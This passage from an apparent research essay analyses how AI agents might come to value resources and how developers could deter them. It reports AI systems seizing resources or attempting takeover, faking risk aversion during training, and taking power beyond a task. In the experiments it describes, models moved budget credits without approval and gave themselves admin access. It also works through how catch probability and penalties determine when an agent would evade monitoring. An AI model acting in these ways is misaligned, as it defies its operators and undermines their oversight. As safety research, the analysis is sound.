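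Carlsmith distinguishes between shaping an AI's motivations and shaping its options, and he expects developers to need both. The form of the preference determines which options they should restrict. If better monitoring cuts the chance of success from 99.5 to 95 per cent, it stops the near-tie agent, and it stops the linear agent from trying for a million units but not for a billion. To prevent that, developers would have to reduce the possible gain or make success very unlikely.

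### What it takes to deter each agent

Developers could also try to build a penalty for taking resources into the agent's main goal. Any positive penalty per unit would make an agent with a strict tie-breaker prefer not to take them, but a linear agent would still take them if the penalty per unit were smaller than w.

A penalty often applies only if someone notices. Suppose M falls by 0.0001 points for each unit the agent takes without permission, but only if the operators catch it. The expected penalty per unit is then 0.0001 multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With w = 0.000001, the linear agent takes nothing while that chance is above 1 per cent, and everything it can reach once the chance is lower. The near-tie agent with τ = 1 takes a million units when the chance is 1 per cent, and two million when it is 0.5 per cent. The strict tie-breaker takes nothing unless it is certain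 it won't get caught.

Since developers don't know w, they would have to set the penalty high to be safe, which would also discourage useful spending. If the penalty is 0.0001 points per unit, the agent won't buy a unit of computing power that would improve its work by 0.00005 points. A tiny penalty is enough to stop a strict tie-breaker and would hardly affect the agent's work. Either penalty works only if the agent cares about it, and writing it into the reward function doesn't guarantee that.

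The penalty needed to deter a gamble grows with the prize. If a linear agent has a 99 per cent chance of seizing a billion units, failure has to lower M by 99,000 points to deter it. For a trillion units, the figure is 99 million. No realistic job is worth that much on a scale where perfect work scores 100.

### Training AIs to value extra resources less

Changing the shape of the preference would avoid this escalation. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs so that each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. They recommend aiming for the utility function

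u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where x is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α determines how quickly the value levels off. With α = 0.01, the AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its utility is already 0.993 at $500 and can never exceed 1.

Capping the AI's utility at 1 is meant to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the whole universe if it rebels, and a 51 per cent chance that the developers will keep a promise to pay it if it cooperates. Rebelling has an expected utility of at most 0.5. Cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 × u(x), where x is the promised payment, and this exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued resources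 linearly would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating, even if it trusted the developers completely.

Developers wouldn't have to get α exactly right. If it were 10,000 times smaller, they would have to pay about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for the work of a very capable AI. If α were much too large, the AI would take small, safe gains dishonestly. For example, it might steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success instead of working for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

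With this function, the AI's choices between gambles also don't depend on how rich it already is. An AI that valued money logarithmically would take bigger risks as its wealth grew.

Thornley and MacAskill want the function to describe how the AI values resources for any purpose, including making paperclips, and not just a faint preference for them. If training made only the AI's intrinsic liking for resources level off, an AI whose main goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would still gamble for the means to make them. If training made only the main goal level off, the AI would keep a linear preference for resources, which could lead it to take the gambles in the table.

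A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that diminishing returns are also needed to stop an AI from using up the world's resources to become more certain that it has finished its task. Diminishing returns probably wouldn't be enough, because such an AI stops only if using each extra unit of resources has some downside for it.

The curve that flattens for gains is very steep for losses. At α = 0.01, losing $500 from a starting point of zero gives a utility of about −147, so the AI would give up a great deal to avoid a small chance of that loss. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an AI whose only goal was human welfare might disobey an instruction that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if the instruction was well worth following. They advise against combining their proposal with such a goal.

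### Would risk aversion hold up?

Even if the training works, it protects people only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. An AI with α = 0.01 that was certain of receiving $800 would rebel only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97 per cent. Thornley and MacAskill accept that extremely powerful AIs might be that confident. They hope to first pay less powerful AIs to reveal their misalignment and help with safety research.

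In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter argued that a strong AI might take over to stop humans from interfering with its goals, since that would reduce its risk. A defender of the proposal agreed that it would eventually fail as AIs became more powerful, but expected the AIs to be useful for alignment research well before then.

Michael Dickens, commenting on Thornley and MacAskill's summary of the proposal, raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI any particular preference. He argued that if developers could make one reliably risk-averse, they could presumably also stop it from wanting paperclips. Thornley replied that he was unsure about superintelligent AIs but thought the chances were somewhat better for earlier ones. The full report adds that risk aversion is a larger target than full alignment, because the AI may have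 almost any final goal as long as it values resources in roughly the right way.

Another commenter, Ryan, thought developers might prefer AIs that take risks. A reckless AI could attempt a takeover early, fail, and give everyone a warning, whereas a cautious one might wait until it could win. Thornley answered that an AI would try only if it had some real chance of success. He also suggested giving AIs small sums to spend freely. If an AI was told to donate its money and bought paperclips instead, it would reveal its misalignment without any danger. Ryan doubted that people would take this as seriously as a failed takeover, though he still guessed that risk-averse AIs would be better than risk-neutral ones. I think a failed takeover would be more persuasive evidence, but relying on it means risking that the first serious attempt succeeds.

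Some evidence suggests that this kind of training partly works. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large prizes. It chose the safe option about 2 per cent of the time before training and about 70 per cent after training on worked answers. Two other training methods reached 52 and 39 per cent. These are large improvements, but an AI that took the risky option 30 per cent of the time would have a 97 per cent chance of taking it at least once in ten independent opportunities.

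Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried a different method on four models in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as it did with that description in its prompt. The two Gemma models learned to match their prompted behaviour closely, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, however, the best Qwen versions gave the intended answer 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the standard format.

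In the description, the character also had no interest in accumulating far more resources than it could need, but the models' scores on a test of wealth-seeking changed little. Training affected their choices between gambles more than their answers about whether they wanted wealth. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues had not intended.

These tests all use hypothetical choices. Thornley and MacAskill admit that an AI that already had ambitious long-term goals and understood it was in training could pretend to be risk-averse and rebel later. They mainly hope that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it has such goals.

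### Satisfying cheap preferences

Alex Mallen makes a related proposal in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026). He thinks developers should usually satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this is easy to do, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. For example, an AI might want a high score on each task without caring whether the score affects later versions of itself. Mallen compares such preferences to hunger, which can drive people to steal but is harmless when they have enough to eat.

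To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 per cent chance of the cheap thing it most wants, and adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. An AI with only cheap preferences would then have no reason to rebel unless its chance of success was above 0.99 multiplied by its confidence that the developers would keep paying. If it was 90 per cent confident, the threshold would be about 89 per cent.

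Mallen thinks the biggest obstacle is probably finding out what an AI wants. When he tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, with a $50 donation to charity as the guaranteed payment, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. He also worries that a satisfied AI might put less effort into its work.

The cost of satisfying an agent's faint preference for resources depends on the preference's form. Developers can nearly satisfy a bounded preference with a modest payment, but they can never satisfy a linear one. If the preference is a strict tie-breaker, the agent doesn't need to be paid to protect its main goal, and no payment would persuade it to give up any of that goal.

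Mallen warns that satisfying cheap preferences could make a partly ambitious AI more dangerous. If 90 per cent of an AI's motivation is cheap to satisfy and 10 per cent is ambitious, then once the cheap part is satisfied, its choices depend almost entirely on the ambitious part. He adds that the AI would still be more averse to getting caught than a purely ambitious one, because it would lose its payments if caught.

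An example illustrates both points. Suppose an AI maximises 0.9C + 0.1A, where C is how much it gets of the things it wants that are easy to provide, and A is how far it achieves its ambitious goal, each out of 100. Honest work gives it C = 80 and A = 0, for a score of 72. Secretly gathering power gives it C = 20 and A = 50, for a score of 23, so it works honestly. Now suppose the developers guarantee C = 100 unless they catch it misbehaving. Honest work then scores 90, and gathering power scores 95 if the AI gets away with it.

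If getting caught reduces both C and A to zero, the AI gathers power only when its chance of being caught is below about 5 per cent. An AI with only the ambitious goal would gather power unless it was certain to be caught. If preferences that take few resources to satisfy made up 99.9 per cent of the AI's motivation, the limit would be about 0.05 per cent.

When the main goal is saturated, a faint preference for resources determines the agent's choice in the same way. Once every safe plan gives M = 100, the agent chooses among them by R, even if w is a trillionth. The main goal still affects how the agent treats risky plans, because it could lose the 100 points if one fails.

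This protection lasts only while the agent can still lose what it has. If the developers have already paid it in full and can't take the payment back, and nothing else it values is at stake, it loses nothing by failing. Every agent in the first table would then try to seize the resources if it had any chance of success. Mallen's proposal therefore depends on its condition that developers stop paying an AI they catch undermining them.

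## Which form is training likely to produce?

If an agent has a liking for resources, it is most likely a by-product of training. Whether that liking is linear, bounded or only a tie-breaker therefore depends on what training strengthens and what it leaves alone, rather than on anyone's decision.

### How training could create a liking for resources

In 2024 Alex Turner described one way training could produce a preference for resources. People want agents that finish tasks reliably on their own, so they train agents on many tasks and reinforce whatever gets the tasks done. Many tasks require a little power, such as a bigger budget, a login or more servers, so the agent gains power, finishes the task and earns a reward thousands of times.

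When taking a server earns a reward, training strengthens the circuits in the network that led to it, whether they amount to "take servers when the task needs them" or just "take servers". If the second kind gains enough influence, the agent will also take servers that no task needs.

Turner made up some examples of this. In a mild case, an agent reserves slightly more computing power than it needs and skims a little of the money it earns for its user into its own wallet. He thinks that, apart from the wallet, this would look more like a statistical bias than a plan. In a serious case, the agent rents a server to run a copy of itself and reasons that the backup is for the user's benefit. He suspects that flattery by chatbots has a similar origin, because pleasing the rater earns reward on so many tasks.

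Gwern objected that such habits are only sensible insurance. Another commenter relayed Turner's answer, which was that the circuits Turner has in mind just push towards power, and not as part of a larger plan that needs it. Someone else suggested that gaining power works so often that the agent errs on the side of gaining too much. If either explanation is right and Gwern is wrong, the agent ends up with resources that do nothing for M.

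*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario, also lists a drive to accumulate resources among the goals that training might instil. But Kokotajlo notes that many other things correlate with reward in training, including the goals the developers intended, and that it isn't clear why an agent would learn to pursue resources instead.

Turner's argument gives a reason to expect w to be positive rather than negative, if it isn't zero. It gives less reason to expect a tie-breaker rather than a small weight, or the reverse. The same training also corrects the agent whenever spare servers reduce its reward, so the resulting preference depends on how the two pressures combine.

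### The case for a small weight

Reward is a single number. If designers want an agent to be both accurate and quick, they usually add points for accuracy to points for speed, and the agent learns from the total.

Networks also work largely by addition. A language model scores each possible next word by taking a weighted sum of thousands of internal signals. A signal that tracks resources could add a little to the score of any action that gains them.

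Engineers can program strict priority directly, but a network whose outputs change continuously can only approximate it by cutting off R's influence very steeply as soon as two plans differ on M. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would reward such a steep cutoff.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies how unwanted weights arise in Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the paper's mathematical model, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Some features determine how good the answer is, while others, called spurious, only tend to accompany good answers. The paper proves that, except in special cases, spurious features get some weight, and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

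Their solution is easy to apply to a choice between plans with one feature of each kind. For each pair, let m be the better plan's lead in quality and s its lead in resources. The weight on resources is then proportional to

average(m²) × average(s) − average(ms) × average(m).

This can be zero, which is the exception that "generically" allows for. It is zero if the judges look only at quality and resources, on average, rise in a straight line with quality. Better plans then have more resources, but only as many more as their quality predicts, so resources give the network no new information.

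A network's estimate of quality is never perfect, however, and resources can make up for some of the error. Suppose quality and resources have a correlation of 0.5, and the error in the network's estimate has a quarter of the variance of quality. The formula then gives resources one-sixth as much weight as quality, with both measured in standard deviations. A more capable network would presumably estimate quality better and rely on resources less, but the weight would reach zero only if the estimate were perfect. If the judges themselves favour plans that look well resourced, even a perfect estimate of quality won't remove the weight.

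Moya and colleagues found the same pattern in a small neural network. When they reversed the relation between the spurious features and quality, the network picked the better option only about 25 per cent of the time. Increasing the number of training pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 made no difference, according to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), a post about the paper.

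They also trained a small language model to recommend hotels, using data in which features such as lobby size correlated with true value. It chose correctly 92 per cent of the time in tests that resembled the training data, but only 64 per cent of the time when they reversed the correlation. The correlation in the hotel data was 0.99, far higher than one would expect between resources and quality, so the size of this effect is weak evidence of how large a weight on resources would be.

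Their remedy is to add pairs of equally good options and randomly mark one option in each pair as better. Adding these ties raised the hotel model's score in the reversed test from 64 to 87 per cent. To explain this, the post imagines that each motive in the model votes for the option it favours, more strongly when more is at stake. On a tie, a motive for resources votes for the richer option and is right half the time, but it loses more influence when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. A motive for quality doesn't vote on ties, so it loses no influence.

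This should also weaken a tie-breaker, because it penalises any firm choice between tied options. Developers wouldn't need to know that the agent liked resources, as long as some of the tied pairs differed in resources.

This shrinks a weight but doesn't remove it. In one setting from the linear theory, making a quarter of the pairs ties cuts the weight to at most 38 per cent of its former size. If w started at 0.001, a linear agent that would have given up a point of M for anything over 1,000 units would now need about 2,700. That would do little to restrain an agent that can gain a billion units.

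### Why a weight can look like a tie-breaker

When developers train a language model by reinforcement, they often penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the starting model takes action a, π(a) the probability after training, and r(a) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions the trained model takes, and β determines the strength of the penalty. The best policy is

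π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β).

To see why, let p(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(p(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves β ln Z − β × KL(π, p). The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = p, so p is the best policy.

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, control theorists derived versions of it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

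For two actions a and b, the formula implies that

ln(π(a)/π(b)) = ln(π₀(a)/π₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β.

The left side is the log-odds of a over b after training. It equals the starting model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose the starting model is twice as likely to take an action that brings in extra resources as one that doesn't. The table gives the probability that the trained model takes the first action, depending on how much reward it loses by doing so.

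| Reward lost | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.009% |
| 1 | 0.009% | practically 0 |

At β = 0.1, the leaning is worth β ln 2, or about 0.07 of reward, and the model trades it off against everything else. But if we only saw choices where the options differed by a full point of reward or not at all, the leaning would look like a tie-breaker, because the model would almost never give up a point for resources but would favour them when rewards were equal.

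A small weight looks more like a tie-breaker as β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, shrinks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the general rule that, as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. Developers can get the effect of a smaller β without changing β itself. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if they train in k rounds and measure the penalty in each round from the latest version of the model, the final policy is the same as if they had divided β by k.

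How the agent acts when far more resources are on offer depends on the starting model, because training multiplies that model's leaning by β but doesn't change its shape. Suppose β is 0.1. If the starting model favours the richer action by 2 to 1 whether the extra is $5 or $5 billion, the trained model's preference is bounded and never worth more than 0.07 of reward. If the starting model's log-odds of choosing the richer action rise by 0.001 with each extra unit of resources, the trained model has a linear preference with w = 0.0001. A model that learned from human writing might have a leaning that levels off, as people's liking for money usually does, but that is a guess.

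Developers don't always include the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) still treats the formula as a reasonable approximation even without it, because training rarely runs long enough to move the model far from where it started.

### The case for a tie-breaker

Training tends to remove habits that lower an agent's reward and leave those that don't affect it. If an agent takes extra servers even when this makes its work worse, it scores lower than an agent that doesn't, so training weakens the habit. If it takes them only when this doesn't change its score, training has no such effect.

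Exact ties should be rare when an agent compares uncertain prospects, but pass/fail graders produce them all the time. A program that passes gets the same reward whether or not it leaves a spare server running.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proved, under some simplifying assumptions, how policy gradient methods break such ties when rewards are pass/fail. These methods make an action more likely if it earned a good reward. Of all the policies that always pass, they reach the one closest to the starting model, even without an explicit penalty for moving away from it.

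Suppose the starting model picks plan A 10 per cent of the time, plan B 20 per cent and plan C 70 per cent. A and B pass the test and C fails. Of the policies that always pass, the one closest to the starting model drops C and keeps A and B in their old proportions, so the trained model picks A a third of the time and B two-thirds. If B leaves the agent with more resources than A, the trained model still picks B twice as often, however many resources C would have brought. The starting model's preference therefore matters only among plans that earn the same reward.

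To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones. Naming any digit of the right kind counted as correct, so many solutions were equally good. Reinforcement learning kept the network closer to its original state than training on fixed labels did. Language models showed a similar pattern on maths, science and tool-use tasks.

At a tie, however, these agents only lean towards resources, while a strict tie-breaker always takes them. Some kinds of training can turn a leaning into a firm rule. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising the average reward pushes a policy towards a single outcome, and the penalty for leaving the starting model only opposes that push. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* explains how a small β can make this worse. If a network can't represent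 the ideal spread of passing answers, it may come closer to it by settling on one.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues found an extreme case in self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions, the model ended up in whichever group it had slightly favoured at the start. No strength of penalty prevented this. The same process could lead an agent with a slight initial leaning towards resources to take them at nearly every tie. It could also strengthen a slight leaning away from them.

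### Gradient descent's own tie-breaker

Mathematicians have proved that, in one case, training gives strict priority to reducing the error and then breaks ties, although nobody wrote a second goal into the program. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the parameters (the network's internal numbers) in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In least-squares regression with more parameters than data points, infinitely many combinations of parameter values fit the data perfectly. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes small enough steps, it reaches the perfect fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared parameters. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) includes this result.

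Suppose there are two parameters, u and v, and one data point, which the parameters fit when u + 2v = 5. The settings (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it. At every step, the error falls fastest in the direction (1, 2), so from (0, 0) the parameters move in that direction and stop at (1, 2). The sum of squares there is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

If the parameters start elsewhere, such as at (4, 0), they stop at (4.2, 0.4), the perfect fit nearest to their starting point. This result is a special case of a theorem in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022).

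Unlike plain gradient descent, a small penalty on the squared parameters gives up a little accuracy to make the parameters smaller. If we add 0.05 × (u² + v²) to half the squared error, the best setting is about (0.98, 1.96), which misses the data point by about 0.1. The penalty therefore acts like a weighted preference for small parameters.

The theorem is about parameters, and a network with small parameters can have any goal, so the theorem doesn't show that training gives agents tie-breakers. It also concerns how training chooses among networks, not how the chosen network makes decisions. Training could give strict priority to reward and still pick an agent that maximises M + wR, if that agent scored perfectly with the smallest parameters.

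The theorem is also hard to extend to real networks. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. For these networks, the smallest-norm result is exact in special cases, such as when the inputs are at right angles to one another, but otherwise it may hold only approximately.

Even closeness in parameters is a poor guide to behaviour. In the digits experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of an earlier task a network forgot. The divergence of its outputs from the original network's explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far its parameters had moved explained between 34 and 58 per cent.

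### Weights that training doesn't remove

If training removed every habit that reduced reward, a positive weight could survive only where it had no effect on M. But real training is finite and noisy. Suppose training misses losses of up to 0.1 points, and R never exceeds 100 units during training. An agent with w = 0.001 never gives up more than 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points, so its weight survives. If the agent can later obtain a million units, the same weight makes them worth 1,000 points.

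A threshold of 0.1 points is plausible. If scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points, two agents would each have to do about 80,000 tasks before a true difference of 0.1 points equaled two standard errors. A difference of 0.0001 points would take a million times as many. The same noise affects the updates in gradient descent, although gradient descent doesn't compare finished agents this way.

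Rounding can hide small losses too. Shenfeld and colleagues found that many reinforcement learning updates had no effect when they stored the parameters in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The changes were too small to alter the stored numbers. A more precise format fixed this, but the models performed the same with either format.

To ensure that a million units are worth less than a point, developers would need to keep w below 0.000001. If R stays below 100 in training, they would have to correct losses as small as 0.0001 points. Simulated chances to take 100,000 units would make this much easier, because a weight of 0.000001 could then lead to losses of up to 0.1 points, but the agent would have to believe the chances were real.

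A strict tie-breaker also survives this training, and so does a near-tie rule with a tolerance of up to 0.1. Training can't distinguish a linear preference from a bounded one either. An agent that values R units at 0.001 × R/(1 + R/1,000) points values 100 units at 0.091 points, almost the same as the linear agent's 0.1. It values a million units at only about one point, while the linear agent values them at 1,000.

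Since training treats all these preferences alike, the outcome depends on which is easiest for a network to learn. Adding influences together seems easier to learn than comparing M exactly and then comparing R, so a small weight that looks like a tie-breaker during training seems more likely than a true tie-breaker. Whether that weight is linear in R is much harder to predict, and it matters more for what the agent would do if it could obtain a billion units.

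### Motives that depend on the situation

The agent's motives may not fit either structure. Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways an AI could combine goals. In a weighted compromise, it balances both goals in every decision. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal when some condition holds and the other when it doesn't, without trading them off.

One of his examples is a small network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it towards the corner. Its rule was roughly to go to the top right and then look for the cheese.

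An agent with an if-else liking for resources might hoard computing power whenever it manages servers and show no interest in money anywhere else. It could ignore a billion dollars that it could take without losing any M, which even an agent with a strict tie-breaker would take. When managing servers, it might give up a lot of M for a few machines. We could then learn little about its behavior in one setting from tests in another.

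Kokotajlo's description of a company with a lofty mission is closer to a near-tie rule. He thinks such a company often rules out whatever plainly conflicts with the mission, then picks the remaining option that brings the most profit, power or prestige. He describes many people similarly, but leaves open whether AI agents will behave like this.

If they do, the agent's choice depends on how obvious a loss of M is, rather than how large. An agent could refuse a trivial but blatant breach of its main goal and accept an enormous loss that it could explain away. Greater capability might make this worse, since a better reasoner can find more excuses.

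Kokotajlo and two colleagues estimated how likely each kind of compromise was to feature prominently in an AI that can do a research engineer's job. They gave 80, 90 and 80 per cent for if-else compromises, and 40, 90 and 80 per cent for weighted ones. An AI could have both kinds. They described themselves as extremely uncertain, but none of them thought it safe to assume that goals would always combine in a single sum.

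*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains how such mixtures could arise. The model treats an AI as a collection of patterns that influence its actions, with some patterns active only in certain contexts. Patterns gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. An AI could therefore earn the highest possible reward with a mixture of narrow motives, each suited to a few kinds of task.

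The paper mentions resources only in a footnote. A motive to gather resources could help an AI earn reward in coding tasks, but only alongside other motives, because resources alone don't complete a task. That fits well with a faint preference for resources, which would be one influence among many, with as much weight as was useful in training.

Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to expect broader motives. When an AI is given a new kind of task, a narrow habit from another task doesn't help, so training strengthens motives that apply everywhere. A general liking for resources would have this advantage over a liking for spare servers in coding tasks. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a handful of narrow motives may cover them.

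An AI may lose reasoning that it never uses in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this point about AIs that seek reward only as a means to some long-term goal. In training, such an AI never needs the reasoning that tells it when to stop seeking reward, so that reasoning may atrophy and leave an AI that simply wants reward. Training could erode strict priority in a similar way. If taking resources never conflicts with the main goal in training, the agent never uses the reasoning that puts that goal first, and it may end up simply liking resources, with no rule about when the main goal should override that liking.

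### Reflection after training

All of these arguments assume that an agent keeps the motives training gave it. In a comment on Mallen and Shlegeris's post, habryka wrote that their model leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen and Shlegeris themselves say that long reasoning could produce preferences that have little to do with what training rewarded.

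Reflection could easily remove a near-tie rule, because an agent that noticed its choices running in a circle would have a reason to adopt a more consistent rule, such as a weight or strict priority. The effect of reflection on a context-bound liking for servers is harder to predict, because the agent might dismiss the liking as a quirk or decide that it had cared about resources all along.

A small linear weight is more likely to survive than a tie-breaker. Suppose an agent maximises M + 0.001R, where M measures its main goal and R its resources, and it expects to gain a million units of resources. If it deleted its preference for resources and stopped pursuing them, it would lose up to 1,000 points by its current standards, so it has a strong reason to keep the preference.

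## What do experiments on language models show?

An experimenter could tell these preferences apart by making an agent many offers, separately varying how many resources it gains and how much of its main goal it loses by accepting. For each gain in R, the experimenter would look for the largest loss of M that the agent accepts. The table gives this loss for four agents. The near-tie agent has a tolerance of 0.5 points. Both weighted agents have w = 0.001, but the bounded one never values resources at more than one point.

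| Gain in R | Strict tie-breaker | Near-tie rule | Weighted, linear | Weighted, bounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.99 |

On a graph with the gain along the bottom and the loss up the side, the strict tie-breaker's switching line is flat at zero and the near-tie agent's is flat at 0.5. The linear agent's line slopes upwards. The bounded agent's line rises at first, then levels off at a loss of about one point.

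Varying only the loss isn't enough. If the gain is always 1,000 units, the near-tie agent and the bounded agent both stop accepting at a loss of 0.5 points, so this test can't distinguish them. Varying only the gain is more informative, but only if the agent switches from refusing to accepting. With the loss fixed at 0.8 points, the linear agent starts accepting above 800 units and the bounded agent above 4,000. The strict tie-breaker and the near-tie agent refuse any amount, so a switch would rule them both out. If the agent always refuses, it could be either of those two or a weighted agent with a smaller w.

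Some of the offers have to involve no loss to the main goal, because an agent with a strict tie-breaker and an agent with no preference for resources make the same choices whenever there is any loss. The resources also have to be useless for the main goal, or the agent might take them as a means to it.

### Chance in the model's choices

Language models complicate the test because they choose partly at random. A program draws each word by chance, using the scores that the model gives the candidates. If options a and b have scores u(a) and u(b), the odds of a over b are

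exp((u(a) − u(b))/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. This rule is known as softmax. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that it is equivalent to a standard model in economics, in which a person adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the highest total. Here the temperature sets the size of the noise.

With finite scores, no option has a probability of zero. Suppose a model's score for a plan rises by 10 for each point of M, T is 1, and the model has no preference for resources. It will still accept a loss of 0.1 points 27 per cent of the time, and a loss of 0.5 points 0.7 per cent of the time. An experimenter who attached resources to those offers might conclude that the model had a small tolerance and used it to gain resources. To check, the experimenter would need offers with the same losses but no added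 resources.

Strict priority is even harder to observe, because a model whose scores change gradually with M can only approximate it. It would also take a great many runs to tell "never" from "rarely". If a model refuses an offer in all 50 runs of an experiment, its true rate of acceptance could still be nearly 6 per cent, and a score difference of only 2.8 would produce that rate. Setting the temperature to zero removes the noise, since the program then always takes the option with the highest score. But at an exact tie, even a slight bias, such as one towards whichever option is labelled A, determines the choice.

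The slope of the switching line can still distinguish a linear agent from a near-tie agent despite all this. An experimenter can define the switching point as the loss that the model accepts half the time. When the gain doubles, that point doubles for a linear agent and stays the same for a near-tie agent.

### When taking resources costs almost nothing

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer. Each model worked through ten tasks in one conversation, ten times under each of four sets of instructions, for 2,800 tasks in total. In one task, the model had to create an account that let an auditor read the system's logs. A power-seeking model might create the account and also give itself full administrative access without a password. Another AI model read the records and flagged anything that went beyond what the task needed.

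The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acquiring resources, a category that included hoarding and collecting unneeded data, averaged only 0.87 per cent before this correction. In two of the four sets of instructions, the researchers told the models they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests, but this didn't raise the average rate of power-seeking. To check the judge, Azarm and colleagues also explicitly told one model to acquire extra privileges, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

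Power-seeking of all kinds was more common on longer tasks. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. The pattern held when the researchers compared runs of the same task, but within individual models it was clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2. Confusion may explain some of Gemini's flagged cases. It could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it sometimes guessed from the next one's name what to do and started without waiting for instructions.

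If extra access had no downside, a strict tie-breaker for resources would have led these models to take it nearly every time, and they hardly ever did. But they had reason to see it as a loss, because they were supposed to use no more access than their work required. If M includes respecting that limit, even a trivial breach is enough to stop a strict tie-breaker. The flagged cases are ambiguous too, because Azarm and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which extra power would be useful. A model that took it may have wanted it only for the task. The judge was no clearer than the models about what each task strictly required, and the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks it hadn't flagged. Each task also lasted at most 25 turns, which left little time for hoarded resources to become useful.

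Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, separate whether an action is useful from whether it is permitted. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits, and the shortcut is to move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

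In two of the versions, the rules allowed the shortcut. The differences Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report imply that models took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task, and in about 1 of 210 when it didn't. When the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if the researchers had blocked that procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. So these models took shortcuts mainly to finish the job.

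Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits and noted that finance would reconcile them later. GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished.

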